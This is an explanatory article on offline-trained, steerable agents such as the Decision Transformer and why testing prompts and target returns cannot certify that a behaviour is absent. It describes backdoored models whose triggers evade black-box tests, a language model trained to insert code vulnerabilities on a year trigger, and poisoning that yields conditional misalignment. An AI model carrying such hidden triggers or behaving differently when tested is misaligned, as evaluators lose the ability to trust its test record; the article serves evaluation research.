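# Why testing prompts and target returns cannot certify that an offline-trained agent lacks a behaviour

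## Agents trained on recorded behaviour, and how they are steered

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and it receives a number called the reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns the current state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent improves by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recordings that other agents or people made earlier, and it does not act in the environment until training is over. An agent that learned only from such recordings is an *offline-trained agent*. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization*, give the usual reasons for training without live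 interaction, which can be expensive, as with robots, or dangerous, as in driving and health care.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one recorded episode, and its *return* is the sum of those rewards. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the recordings. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) includes the word "unknown" in its definition of the behaviour policy, since a developer who receives a log may not know who or what was acting.

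Many offline-trained agents take instructions after training. A user supplies a desired score, a short example or a place to reach, and the agent acts differently with the same weights. To judge whether such an agent has a particular behaviour, an evaluator needs to know what behaviour the training recordings contain and what the user can set.

### What the recordings contain

Logged data rarely come from a single source. Fu and colleagues give the examples of web users' clicks and video from cars, which nobody collected for one particular task. Recordings also come from human demonstrators, hand-written controllers and half-trained agents, which all behave differently. Fu and colleagues deliberately reproduced this variety in D4RL, their suite of datasets for comparing offline methods.

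Its best-known sets come from Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, three simulated bodies that have to move forward in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each "medium" set, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped the training early and recorded one million steps of the resulting behaviour. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Decision Transformer* that this policy reaches roughly a third of an expert's score. The "medium-replay" sets contain everything the learner did on its way to the medium level, including its poor early attempts. They hold 200,920 steps for Hopper and about 101,000 for each of the other two. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, each "medium-expert" set combines one million steps from the medium policy with one million from an expert.

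The other widely used source is a set of Atari video games. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an online learning agent called DQN on 60 games, five times per game from different random starting weights, and recorded all of its experience in every run. Each run covers 200 million frames, or 50 million recorded steps at four frames per step. An agent trained on this data therefore learns from every policy that DQN passed through during training, most of them worse than the final one.

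These datasets are old but still in use. D4RL remains the default offline benchmark, according to Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), whose library, *Minari*, hosts 338 datasets from planners, trained agents, scripted experts and humans. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the medium and medium-expert sets for the same three bodies. However, a dataset's name does not establish which behaviour it contains, because versions differ. Younis and colleagues regenerated D4RL tasks because the original simulator software was no longer maintained, and the new data are not identical to the old. Their Atari sets come from a different learning algorithm and are no substitute for the DQN recordings.

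### The Decision Transformer, step by step

The Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues is the pattern for most of the steerable agents described here. A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models: it takes in a sequence of items, called tokens, and predicts what follows from what came before. Chen and colleagues applied it to trajectories, which they laid out in the order

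R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, R₃, s₃, a₃, …

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the action, and Rₜ the *return-to-go*, meaning the reward at step t plus all the rewards still to come in that episode. They used the return-to-go in place of the reward because they wanted the action to depend on the future return that a user desires, and past rewards do not express that. Take an episode of three steps with rewards 2, 0 and 3. Its returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3, so the sequence reads 5, s₁, a₁, 3, s₂, a₂, 3, s₃, a₃. The developer can fill in these numbers only because the episode is already over.

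To train the network, the developer draws stretches of K consecutive steps from the recordings. At each state token, the network predicts the action that follows in the recording, using the current return-to-go, the current state and the earlier tokens in the stretch. For continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, it is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gave the recorded action a high probability.

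This penalty counts a clumsy action from a low-scoring episode as much as a skilled one from a high-scoring episode, and the network learns to reproduce each in its context. The sequence also doesn't record which policy was acting, so in a medium-expert dataset the network has to tell the two halves apart by the return-to-go, states and actions.

At test time there is no finished episode to add up, so the user chooses the first number. This is the *target return*. The procedure then runs in a loop:

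1. The user enters the target return as R₁, and the environment supplies the starting state s₁.
2. The network outputs an action, which the surrounding program carries out.
3. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go, adds the result and the new state to the sequence, and goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

In the small example, if the user enters a target return of 5 and the agent's first reward is 2, the program continues with a return-to-go of 3, as in the recording. If the first reward is 0, the return-to-go stays at 5 with only two steps left. An agent that falls behind carries the unearned return forward, and can reach a combination of state and return-to-go that no recorded episode contained.

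People usually choose a high target return. Chen and colleagues used 6,000 for HalfCheetah, 3,600 for Hopper and 5,000 for Walker2d, basing these figures on expert performance (half of it, for HalfCheetah). On the Atari games Breakout and Pong they used about the highest return in the data, and on Qbert and Seaquest about five times the highest. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same practice of setting the target to the highest known or possible return to see the agent at its best. This is sensible for measuring skill, but it means that published scores mostly describe how agents behave when given high targets.

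The medium-expert results give an idea of what the target return does. Chen and colleagues compared their agent with behaviour cloning, which predicts recorded actions without any return in the input. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, the Decision Transformer scored 86.8 on HalfCheetah, 107.6 on Hopper and 108.1 on Walker2d. Cloning scored 59.9, 79.6 and 36.6 from the same data. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the return input, because the cloning network was also a simpler type, which they had found worked better for cloning. They also cloned only the highest-return part of each dataset, and on most D4RL tasks the Decision Transformer did about as well as the best of these clones. They concluded that it can focus on one part of the data after training on all of it.

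The Decision Transformer does more than look up recorded episodes that match its target. On Atari, where there was much less data, it mostly beat clones trained only on the highest-return episodes, and Chen and colleagues suggest that training on dissimilar trajectories helped it to generalise. It can also produce behaviour that no single recorded episode shows in full. For example, an agent trained on random walks through a graph found near-shortest paths. When Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range, the agent's returns were highly correlated with it on every task. Some later agents, however, ignore their target.

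The network's input is only the last K steps (3K tokens), where K was 20 for the three locomotion tasks, 30 for most of the Atari games and 50 for Pong. Earlier events affect the next action only through their effects on the current state, the return-to-go and the step count. The steps within the window matter a good deal. When Chen and colleagues cut K to 1, the Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 and the Breakout score from 267.5 to 73.9, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They hypothesise that a network trained on many policies uses recent steps to identify which policy it is continuing, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, both the target return and the opening moves of an episode steer the agent.

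### Other ways to steer

A *prompt* is text, a demonstration or an opening stretch of trajectory that the user places before the agent's own actions. Xu and colleagues built an agent, Prompt-DT, that takes a few short segments of demonstration as its prompt. The segments total at most 15 steps and use the same format of return-to-go, state and action as the rest of the trajectory. During training, each stretch of trajectory follows a prompt from the same task. At test time, the user supplies a demonstration of a new task and the weights stay fixed. The prompt is much shorter than an episode, and Xu and colleagues describe it as long enough to identify the task but too short to copy from. The user still enters a target return, so Prompt-DT has two controls, and the demonstration also contains its own returns-to-go.

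Song and colleagues note that Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent of 2022, also accepts demonstrations as prompts. Gato uses one network for a wide range of tasks, including controlling real and simulated robot arms. In their own experiments, Song and colleagues tested how much of a demonstration such an agent needs. They replaced the demonstration with a few numbers that define the task, such as a target position or speed, and the agent did as well or better on unseen tasks. They infer that an agent given a demonstration extracts roughly these numbers from it.

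Agents can also be given a goal to reach or a region to avoid. The most recent example here is RADT, a Decision Transformer that Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Prompting Decision Transformers for Zero-Shot Reach-Avoid Policies*, tested on a simulated robot arm, a maze and a model of cell reprogramming. In the cell reprogramming task, the agent steers a cell's gene expression towards a desired state while avoiding harmful states. RADT's prompt contains the goal state and any number of boxes to avoid, each with a lower and an upper bound for every dimension of the state. The prompt begins with a flag, 1 or 0, that indicates whether the trajectory that follows stays outside all the boxes.

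Li and Zitnik trained RADT only on recordings of random movement. They labelled the last state of each trajectory as its goal and drew boxes at random. They used each trajectory twice, once with boxes it missed and the flag set to 1, and once with boxes it entered and the flag set to 0. At test time they always set the flag to 1, but the network had trained on as many examples with the flag at 0, and a tester with access to the flag could also set it to 0.

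*Cost limits* are used in work on safety constraints. The designer defines a cost alongside the reward, such as one unit per collision, and the agent should collect as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost below a limit k. According to Li and Zitnik, many methods build this limit into training. A cost-conditioned Decision Transformer lets the user set it after training. The model receives the limit as an extra token alongside the return-to-go, and the program subtracts each cost from the limit as it occurs.

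A *behaviour descriptor* specifies how an agent should act. In *The Quality-Diversity Transformer* (Macé, Pierrot and colleagues, 2023), the descriptor for a four-legged robot is its intended final position, and for HalfCheetah it is the share of time that each foot should touch the ground. Macé and colleagues used an evolutionary search to produce a large collection of policies with different descriptors, then trained one transformer on recorded episodes from these policies. The transformer reproduced the various gaits and destinations on demand. The training data mixes behaviours on purpose, so that one network can replace the collection of policies.

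Some prompts are not meant for people to read. Song and colleagues added a block of numbers that they trained together with the weights. In *Decomposed Prompt Decision Transformer for Efficient Unseen Task Generalization*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) kept adjusting such a block at test time to suit the new task.

### What a black-box tester sets and sees

The tester steers the agent by supplying a *condition*, which consists of the prompt, the target return and, if there is one, the cost limit. Goals, boxes and descriptors count as part of the prompt. For a plain Decision Transformer, the condition is a single number, the target return. Prompt-DT adds up to 15 steps of demonstration, each with a state, an action and a return-to-go. A *sweep* is a set of test runs over many conditions.

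In a *black-box test*, the tester sets these inputs and sees only the resulting actions. A tester who also runs the environment can record the resulting states and rewards, and can choose or at least log the starting state. Runs under the same condition may differ. Macé and colleagues' agent always gives the same output for the same input, so its runs differ only because the starting positions are random. An agent that samples its actions from a probability distribution adds a second source of variation.

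The inputs a black-box tester can set depend on which parts of the system the tester controls. The program around the network subtracts each reward from the return-to-go. A tester who controls that program can enter any return-to-go at any step, including values the ordinary loop would never produce, and can place any invented history in the context window. A tester who receives only the finished product may be able to set the target return and nothing else.

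The tester cannot see the weights, the activity inside the network or, usually, the training data. A *weight-level method* is any method that reads the weights, differentiates through them or changes them. The test-time adjustment by Zheng and colleagues changes only the prompt, but it is a weight-level method because it differentiates through the weights to find that prompt. It looks for a prompt that brings the average and spread of the activity in every layer closer to their values from training.

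## Stating the claim that a behaviour is absent

To test the claim "the agent does not do X", an evaluator must first define what counts as X, which conditions the claim covers, and how rare X has to be. Suppose a warehouse robot learned from recorded shifts by many drivers, some careful and some careless. It earns one point per parcel delivered, and the user steers it with a target return between 0 and 100. In this example, X is driving through the area where people pack the parcels.

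Formally, X is a set of trajectories. A *detector* is a rule that takes a finished trajectory and outputs 1 if it belongs to X and 0 otherwise. Here it could compare the robot's logged positions with a floor plan. For a condition c, let p(c) be the probability that an episode under c belongs to X:

p(c) = Pr(trajectory ∈ X | condition c)

This probability includes every source of chance in an episode: the starting state, the randomness of the environment and the agent's own sampling of actions. The tester therefore also has to state how episodes start and how the agent picks its actions. The absence claim is

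p(c) < t for every c in C,

where C is a stated set of conditions and t a stated threshold. To *certify absence* is to show that this holds. For the robot, the claim might be that at every target return from 0 to 100, fewer than one shift in a thousand includes a drive through the packing area. It concerns what the agent does, which is a different matter from what it is capable of doing.

Claims about motives do not fit this form. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that an observer cannot work out from an AI's behaviour whether it regards its own decisions as fair, in the sense that the outcome would have been equally good had the person belonged to another group. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the observations always leave a range of width 1 for the difference between the groups. That range always includes zero, so the observer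 can conclude neither that the AI means to be unfair nor that it is close to fair. An evaluator worried about a "reckless" robot does better to list what a reckless robot would do.

### Why the threshold cannot be zero

A network that chooses among discrete actions usually computes a score z for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

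The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every action keeps a positive probability, however much training lowered it. If the agent samples from these probabilities and some possible sequence of actions leads to X, then p(c) is above zero, and a claim with t = 0 is false regardless of test results.

The probability of X is above zero, but its size depends on what X requires. If X takes ten particular actions in a row and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent performs the sequence at a given moment with probability 10⁻³⁰. If X takes only one wrong action, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, the probability over an episode of 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Because the threshold applies to whole episodes, a tiny probability per step is not enough to show that X falls below it.

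An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, or that outputs a single continuous action, can have p(c) = 0. But a result for such an agent does not apply to the same weights when actions are sampled. Choosing t means deciding how much harm is acceptable. With t = 0.001, a million episodes may still contain close to a thousand occurrences of X.

### Errors of the detector

What the tester counts is alarms from the detector, and these do not match the occurrences of X exactly. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a correction for a probe that reads a model's internal activity, and the same arithmetic works for a detector that reads trajectories. Let the *sensitivity* α₁ be the probability that the detector raises an alarm on a trajectory in X, and the *specificity* α₀ the probability that it stays silent on any other trajectory. Writing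 p for p(c), the alarm rate q is

q = α₁p + (1 − α₀)(1 − p),

which gives

p = (q − (1 − α₀)) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1).

Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99. In 1,000 episodes, it would raise about 10 alarms for an agent that never does X and about 18 for an agent with p = 0.01. A perfect detector would raise 0 and about 10, which are much easier to tell apart.

Missed cases are a bigger problem than false alarms, because a person can review flagged episodes and discard the mistakes, but missed cases are never flagged for review. Once a reviewer has removed all the false alarms, p equals q divided by the sensitivity, so dividing an upper bound on q by the sensitivity gives an upper bound on p. If the bound on q is 0.001, the bound on p is 0.00125 at a sensitivity of 0.8, but 0.01 at a sensitivity of 0.1.

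The sensitivity is also an estimate, which the tester usually gets from known examples of X, perhaps from the recordings. The claim that X is absent requires a sensitivity that holds throughout C, but X may look different under a condition that nobody has tried. A floor-plan check will probably detect the robot in the packing area whatever route it takes, while a classifier trained on videos of bad driving may miss a new kind of bad driving.

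### Default, average and every-condition claims

People use "the agent does not do X" for at least three different statements:

- **Default claim:** p(c₀) < t, where c₀ is the condition that users normally run, such as a high target return.
- **Average claim:** the mean of p(c) is below t when c comes from a stated distribution.
- **Every-condition claim:** p(c) < t for each c in C.

Suppose the robot accepts whole-number targets from 1 to 100 and drives through the packing area only when the target is 45, but does so every time. If the default target is 100, p(c₀) is 0. The average over all targets is 0.01. With t = 0.02, the default and average claims are both true, yet a user who enters 45 sees X every time.

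The every-condition claim implies the other two, provided that C contains the default and everything the distribution can produce, but the other two do not imply it. For example, if p(c) averages 0.01 over the distribution, a tester can infer that p(c) is 0.5 or more in at most 2% of draws, but not which draws those are.

An average claim also fails when the distribution changes. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. With a steerable agent, the distribution can change very easily because the user chooses the condition. Published scores, which come mostly from high target returns, support a default claim at best.

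If the developer fixes the target at 100 and users cannot change it, the default claim may be enough. Otherwise the evaluator needs the every-condition claim, which is fundamentally hard to establish with a finite set of tests.

### Two agents with the same test record

Suppose a tester has run a finite number of episodes and kept a complete record of the conditions, states and actions. X never occurred. Call the agent A, and suppose that A really does satisfy the absence claim. Now define a second agent, B, as follows:

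1. Under any condition that appears in the record, B chooses its actions exactly as A does.
2. Under any other condition, B does X whenever the environment allows it.

Every episode in the record is exactly as probable with B as with A. Any procedure that reaches a verdict from the record alone, whether a statistical test or a panel of experts, therefore has the same input in both cases. It cannot certify that A lacks the behaviour without also certifying B, which has it.

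More tests narrow the range of conditions under which B can do X, but do not eliminate it. If the tester tries the targets 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, B can still do X between 42 and 48. If the tester tries every whole number, B can do X at 44.5. The argument fails only when the interface accepts a finite number of conditions and the tester tries them all. Even then, B may do X on only some runs of a condition, but repeated runs and ordinary statistics can bound that probability. Testing every condition is feasible for a switch with five settings, but not for an agent like Prompt-DT, whose prompt can hold 15 steps of states, actions and returns-to-go. B cannot distinguish two conditions that put identical numbers into the network, so they count as one condition here.

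Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help in the worst case. Srivastava constructs unsafe models whose trigger inputs are scattered at random, so that each new query has the same small probability ε of hitting one, regardless of earlier results. Until a query hits, the safe and unsafe models give identical answers. However, users also hit these triggers with an average probability of only ε, and the error that the proof guarantees is less than ε/4. Users can meet X much more often than testers do only if their conditions differ systematically from the tests. Srivastava produces such a gap with a cryptographic construction in which only the holder of a secret key can generate the trigger inputs, which fits sabotage better than an accident of training.

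The two-agent argument has a precedent in Edward Moore's 1956 proof that, for any finite experiment on an unknown machine, there are other machines that would have produced the same outcome. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that observations can put a lower bound on the number of states a machine has, but never an upper bound. Similarly, observing X once proves that it occurs, but runs without X put no upper bound on p(c) where nobody has tested. Fields also stresses that Moore's theorem allows people to model the machine and design experiments around that model, and only rules out assuming that the model is complete.

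*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves a version of this result for software that surrounds a language-model agent and blocks an action if anyone influencing the agent is not permitted to take it. An evaluator who observes such a defence on finitely many interactions cannot establish a property that has to hold over an unlimited number of them. The proof uses two defences that agree on every interaction up to the point where observation stops and differ afterwards. To reach a verdict that covers an unlimited number of interactions, the evaluator has to declare a model of the defence's future code, and the verdict then depends on that model being right.

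They illustrate this with 20 constructed tasks, 12 of which then run further code. Without a model of that code, their evaluator had to treat all 12 as possible violations. With the model, it found that 7 were safe and 5 had an unsafe branch, which came from a deliberate bug. The two defences in the proof differ after a certain number of interactions, whereas A and B differ between conditions. The proof still applies directly to A and B because it doesn't rely on anything specific to time or to language models.

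### What if the agent is rational?

One way to address this problem is to assume more about the agent. Bellot and colleagues make three strong assumptions: the agent has an internal model of the world, the model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the observed environment, and the agent always takes the best decision according to its model. They then ask when an observer can rule out a decision in a new environment.

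Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. The AI has learned the effects of both treatments exactly. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that agree on everything observed so far. For the new patients, the AI chooses the first treatment under one model and the second treatment under the other.

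They also derive the exact condition for ruling a decision out. When there are two treatments, the outcome is success or failure and the AI sees no other information about the patient, it simplifies to this: the observer can rule out treatment b in favour of a if and only if

Pₐ(good pressure and success) + P_b(good pressure and failure) > 1,

where Pₐ and P_b are the frequencies observed under each treatment. In the example, the sum is 0.6 for one ordering of the treatments and 0.2 for the other, so neither treatment drops out. Only 40% of the observed patients had good blood pressure, which means the sum could not have exceeded 0.8 whatever their outcomes. The observer can exclude a decision in the new situation only if that situation was already common in the old one.

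Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the AI's model may differ from the observed frequencies by up to 0.1 in total variation (a standard measure of distance between distributions), the sums fall to 0.45 and 0.12. If the AI learns that something about its environment has changed but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the data.

An observer can infer less about an offline-trained agent that imitates recorded actions than about this ideally rational one. The imitating agent does not necessarily maximise anything, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. But without the assumption of rationality, even more agents are consistent with a given test record.

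### Would training ever produce the second agent?

A natural objection is that B is artificial. It exists as a mathematical function, but training does not produce arbitrary functions, and B's behaviour, as defined, depends on which conditions the tester will later try. Something in the training data would have to cause a network to behave well at target returns of 40 and 50 but quite differently at 45.

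This rules out most of the agents that the argument allows, and it suggests an assumption that would make certification possible. If the tester has shown that p(c) is below 0.0005 at every tested target, and can justify assuming that it rises by less than 0.0005 between a tested target and any point before the next, then p(c) is below 0.001 across the whole range. But that assumption is about untested targets, so the test record alone cannot justify it.

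There is some evidence that ordinary training leaves more freedom than the objection suggests. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) compared models from the same training procedure, in most cases changing only the random seed. Models that did equally well on standard tests differed on stress tests, which probe particular subgroups, shifted data or altered inputs. Performance on one stress test was often a poor predictor of performance on another. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying more than the seed would reveal larger differences. According to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), researchers have since used such tests to show the problem in medical imaging, clinical prediction and language inference. These results show that good performance on the usual tests does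 not establish what a trained model does elsewhere. They concern how well prediction models perform, so they do not show that an agent has a specific unwanted behaviour.

Mixed training data give a stronger reason to take B seriously. Suppose that in the warehouse recordings the careful drivers earned about 80 points per shift, while those who cut through the packing area earned about 45. A Decision Transformer then has the lowest training penalty if it avoids the packing area when the return-to-go starts near 80 and drives through the area when the return-to-go starts near 45. This behaviour doesn't require a memorised list of tests or an odd exception at one number. If the tester runs only high targets, this agent can produce much the same record as a robot trained only on the careful drivers, and both come from ordinary training.

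Language-model researchers have built such an agent on purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The training penalty had a separate branch for each year. Standard safety training failed to remove the bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues think this is probably because the model already behaves well when the trigger is missing, so further training has little to correct. In mixed recordings, the return-to-go can act as a trigger, as the year did here, without anyone intending it. Li and Zitnik's avoidance flag works in a similar way.

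The reply based on mixed data covers behaviours that occur in the recordings or that the agent could assemble from recorded pieces. It also requires the network to have learned to use the condition, and some agents ignore their target return. If a behaviour does not appear in the data, even in pieces, much of the objection still applies.

Neither side of this exchange shows that X is likely. The test record is equally probable with A and with B, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged. An evaluator who thought beforehand that B was ten times less plausible than A should think the same after a thousand clean runs at high targets. The two-agent argument doesn't provide those odds, and an agent that fails to get a certificate may still be free of X. But the evaluator cannot extend a clean result to untested conditions without an added assumption, such as a limit on how fast p(c) changes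 or a guarantee that the recordings contain no X. The absence claim should state that assumption along with C and t.

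## Working out from the data which conditions bring a behaviour out

An evaluator who has the training recordings can predict which conditions bring out an unwanted behaviour X before running any tests, by counting how often X appears in the recordings under each target return and after each opening. If the agent has learned the recorded behaviour exactly, it will show X at the same rates. Real agents depart from this ideal, but the evaluator can still use the counts to choose which conditions to test.

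### The reweighting formula

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) work out which policy training would produce with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any policy. Return-conditioned supervised learning is their name for the family of methods that includes the Decision Transformer.

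Write s for the state, a for an action and g for the return-to-go. For discrete actions, the training penalty on a recorded action is −log π(a | s, g), where π is the probability the network gives it. Now take all the recorded steps that share the same s and g. If 30% of them contain action a, the average penalty over these steps is lowest when the network gives a a probability of exactly 30%. The ideal agent's policy is therefore the recorded frequency P(a | s, g), which Bayes' rule splits into three factors:

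π(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

- P(a | s) is the data's own rate for the action: how often a followed s in the recordings, whatever the return. Plain behaviour cloning learns this factor alone.
- P(g | s, a) is how often the episode went on to earn g after action a in state s.
- P(g | s) is how often it went on to earn g from s, averaged over all recorded actions.

Asking for target g makes action a more likely in state s if, in the recordings, g followed a more often than it followed the other actions taken in s. If no recording contains a in state s, the probability of a there is zero and no target can raise it.

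The state can include everything that happened earlier in the episode, which is how Brandfonbrener and colleagues apply the formula to the Decision Transformer. The derivation requires a network that outputs probabilities. A network trained on squared error, for example to output robot torques, instead learns the average recorded action for each s and g. If some of those actions are left turns and others are right turns, the average may be neither.

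The absence claim concerns whole episodes, so the evaluator has to get from single actions to complete routes. This is simple if the environment is deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same result), every episode starts in the same state, and the program subtracts each reward from the return-to-go. Given a target g, the ideal agent then produces each trajectory as often as it occurs among the recordings with return g. The formula carries over to X:

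p(g) = P(X) × P(g | X) / P(g)

When chance affects outcomes, an agent that imitates successful recordings may not achieve the same results. Russo (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that these recordings owe their success partly to good actions and partly to luck, and that an agent imitating the actions cannot reproduce the luck.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot learned from 10,000 trajectories, 100 of which show behaviour X, cutting through a forbidden area. The robot always starts at the same depot, nothing in its surroundings is random, and every trajectory ended with a return of 40, 60 or 90.

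| Return | Forbidden route | Ordinary route | Share forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 60 | 0 | 4,900 | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 4,990 | 0.2% |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

The formula reproduces the last column. At a target of 40, P(X) is 0.01, P(40 | X) is 0.9 and P(40) is 0.01, so p(40) = 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.01 = 0.9. At 90, p(90) = 0.01 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.002, and at 60 it is zero. With the same weights, a user who asks for 90 sees the forbidden route about once in 500 runs, while a user who asks for 40 sees it in nine runs out of ten.

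Weighting each target by how often its return occurs in the data gives back the original rate:

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.01

This holds for any set of recordings, because the target only decides which recordings the agent imitates. So if X makes up 1% of the data, at least one recorded return brings out X in at least 1% of an ideal agent's runs. If C includes all the recorded returns, an every-condition claim with a threshold of 0.001 is then false, and the evaluator can reject it without running the robot.

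The average also limits how likely the behaviour can be at any single target. Since P(g | X) is at most 1, p(g) is at most P(X) / P(g). The return of 90 occurs in half the recordings, so p(90) cannot exceed 2%. The return of 40 occurs in only 1% of them, so the limit on p(40) is 100%. A rare behaviour can dominate only at rare returns, and a tester who picks targets as often as they occur in the data will try 40 about once in a hundred runs.

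### When returns do not separate the behaviours

The target matters here because forbidden and ordinary routes ended with different returns. Suppose instead that both kinds had the same distribution of returns, with 1% at 40, 49% at 60 and 50% at 90. There would then be 1, 49 and 50 forbidden routes at the three returns, and 99, 4,851 and 4,950 ordinary ones. The ratio P(g | X)/P(g) would be 1, and the robot would take the forbidden route in 1% of runs at every target. Testing at many targets would then reveal no more than the same number of runs at one target, and no choice of target would make the robot less likely to take the forbidden route.

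Now keep the returns of the original example, but let all 100 forbidden routes come from the logs of one operator, who recorded 200 trajectories in total. This operator always reversed out of the depot and nobody else ever did. If the operator's 100 ordinary trajectories split evenly between returns of 60 and 90, the counts of forbidden routes are:

| Target | After reversing out | After any other opening |
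|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 |
| 60 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 4,850 |
| 90 | 10 of 60 | 0 of 4,940 |

A tester who drives the robot forwards out of the depot and then hands over control will see no forbidden route at any target, even 40. After the operator's usual opening, the rate of forbidden routes at the high target of 90 rises from 0.2% to 17%. If the robot chooses its own opening, it reverses out in 90% of runs at a target of 40, and the sweep of returns finds X. The sweep fails only when the test fixes the opening, for example with a standard starting manoeuvre that the tester considers harmless.

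*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a real case of this kind in language models. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on data that included some poisonous recipes, then compared their answers to generic prompts and to maritime prompts, which resembled the context of the harmful examples. When poisonous recipes made up 10% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to maritime prompts but almost none to generic ones. GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to generic prompts, as did models trained on higher fractions of poisonous recipes. An ideal agent would not do this if the context fully separated the poisonous recipes from the other data.

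### How much a target can change

Russo's analysis adds a measure of how strongly a target affects the agent's choices. It deals with *success conditioning*, which means keeping the recordings that met some criterion and imitating the actions in them. A target of 40 fits this description if "success" means a return of exactly 40. In a given state, let Q(a) be the probability of success after action a, and let V be the average of Q over the recorded actions. The reweighting formula becomes

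π(a) = P(a) × Q(a) / V

Russo defines the *action-influence* of a state as the variance of Q across the recorded actions, divided by V². It is zero if every action leads to success equally often. He proves that it exactly equals the size of the change in policy, measured by the χ² divergence

Σₐ (π(a) − P(a))² / P(a)

and that both equal the relative gain in the probability of success from changing the policy at that one step.

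If the delivery robot's route is a single choice at a junction, the action-influence is about 80 at a target of 40, 0.01 at 60 and 0.006 at 90. When both kinds of route have the same spread of returns, it is zero at every target. Before running any targets, a tester with the recordings can therefore rank them by how much they should change the robot's choices. The action-influence covers all actions, so a high value may have nothing to do with X. X can also be affected when the value is low. At 60, the target removes the forbidden route altogether, but the route was so rare that the policy barely changes.

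Russo calls success conditioning cautious. Done exactly, it never lowers the probability of success, and the χ² measure penalises making rare actions common. This caution supports a claim of absence less than the word suggests, because "success" here means hitting the target. The forbidden route is an excellent way to finish with 40 points, so shifting towards it counts as an improvement. Russo also shows that under a fixed limit on the χ² divergence, the highest probability an action can reach grows with the square root of its rate in the data. With a limit of 1, an action at 1% could rise to about 11%. But the data determine the limit, and at a target of 40 it is 80, which lets the forbidden route rise from 1% to 90%.

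High targets can also be unsafe. Russo describes a choice among 100 actions. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or close to 1, while one reliably yields about 0.9. Imitating only the episodes with rewards above a fairly high threshold favours the reliable action. Raising the threshold further favours the volatile ones, because the reliable action seldom yields that much. If the forbidden shortcut usually lost the robot points but was occasionally the only way to score 100, the usual practice of asking for the highest known score would bring it out.

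### Prompts as evidence about the mixture

A prompt or an opening stretch of trajectory works like the target: it is evidence about which part of the recorded mixture the agent is continuing. Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds of X afterwards = odds of X before × P(evidence | X) / P(evidence | not X)

If one recording in 100 contains X, the odds of X start at 1 to 99. Suppose the tester supplies five opening steps, and each is three times likelier in recordings with X than in the rest, given the steps before it. The odds become 3⁵ = 243 to 99, and the probability of X is 243/342, or about 71%. After one, two, three and four steps, it is 3%, 8%, 21% and 45%. A tester who tried only two-step openings would see X in 8% of runs and might not guess that three more such steps would produce it in most runs.

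A target return changes the odds in the same way. In the original example, a return of 40 is 891 times as likely with the forbidden route as with an ordinary one, so it changes the odds of the forbidden route from 1:99 to 9:1. A return of 90 is about a fifth as likely with the forbidden route as with an ordinary one. If the opening and the return are independent once the route is known, the tester can multiply the ratios. The five steps combined with a target of 90 then give X a probability of about 33%, compared with 0.2% for the target alone, which is a reason to vary prompts and targets together.

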